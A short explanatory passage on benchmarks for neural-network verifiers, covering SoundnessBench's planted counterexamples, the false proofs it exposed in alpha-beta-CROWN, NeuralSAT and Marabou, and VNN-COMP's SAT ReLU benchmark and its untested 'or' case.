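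Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built test networks with known counterexamples. For each selected centre, they picked a random point near a corner of the L-infinity ball and trained the network to misclassify it by a small lead, while using adversarial training to make the network robust elsewhere in the ball. They kept only the counterexamples that strong gradient attacks failed to find, 206 across 26 networks. A verifier that reports "robust" on any of these instances must be wrong.

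The benchmark exposed errors in three well-known verifiers. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both gave false proofs on networks with average pooling, which replaces small patches of an image with their averages. Both tools relied on the library auto_LiRPA, which treated the patches as if they never overlapped or left gaps. Comparing the two tools' results would not have revealed this shared bug, which the library's developers have since fixed. The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs on 29 instances, and Zhou and colleagues could not determine the exact cause.

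VNN-COMP has included a version of SoundnessBench since 2025, as well as SAT ReLU, which translates 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable logic formulas into networks. SAT ReLU can therefore expose both false proofs and false alarms.

Neither design tests the "or" in an untargeted query. The networks of Zhou and colleagues have only two classes, so their queries need no "or". SAT ReLU joins its two output conditions with "and". To test how a verifier handles the "or", a user needs a network with at least three classes and known answers, such as the example network at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2.
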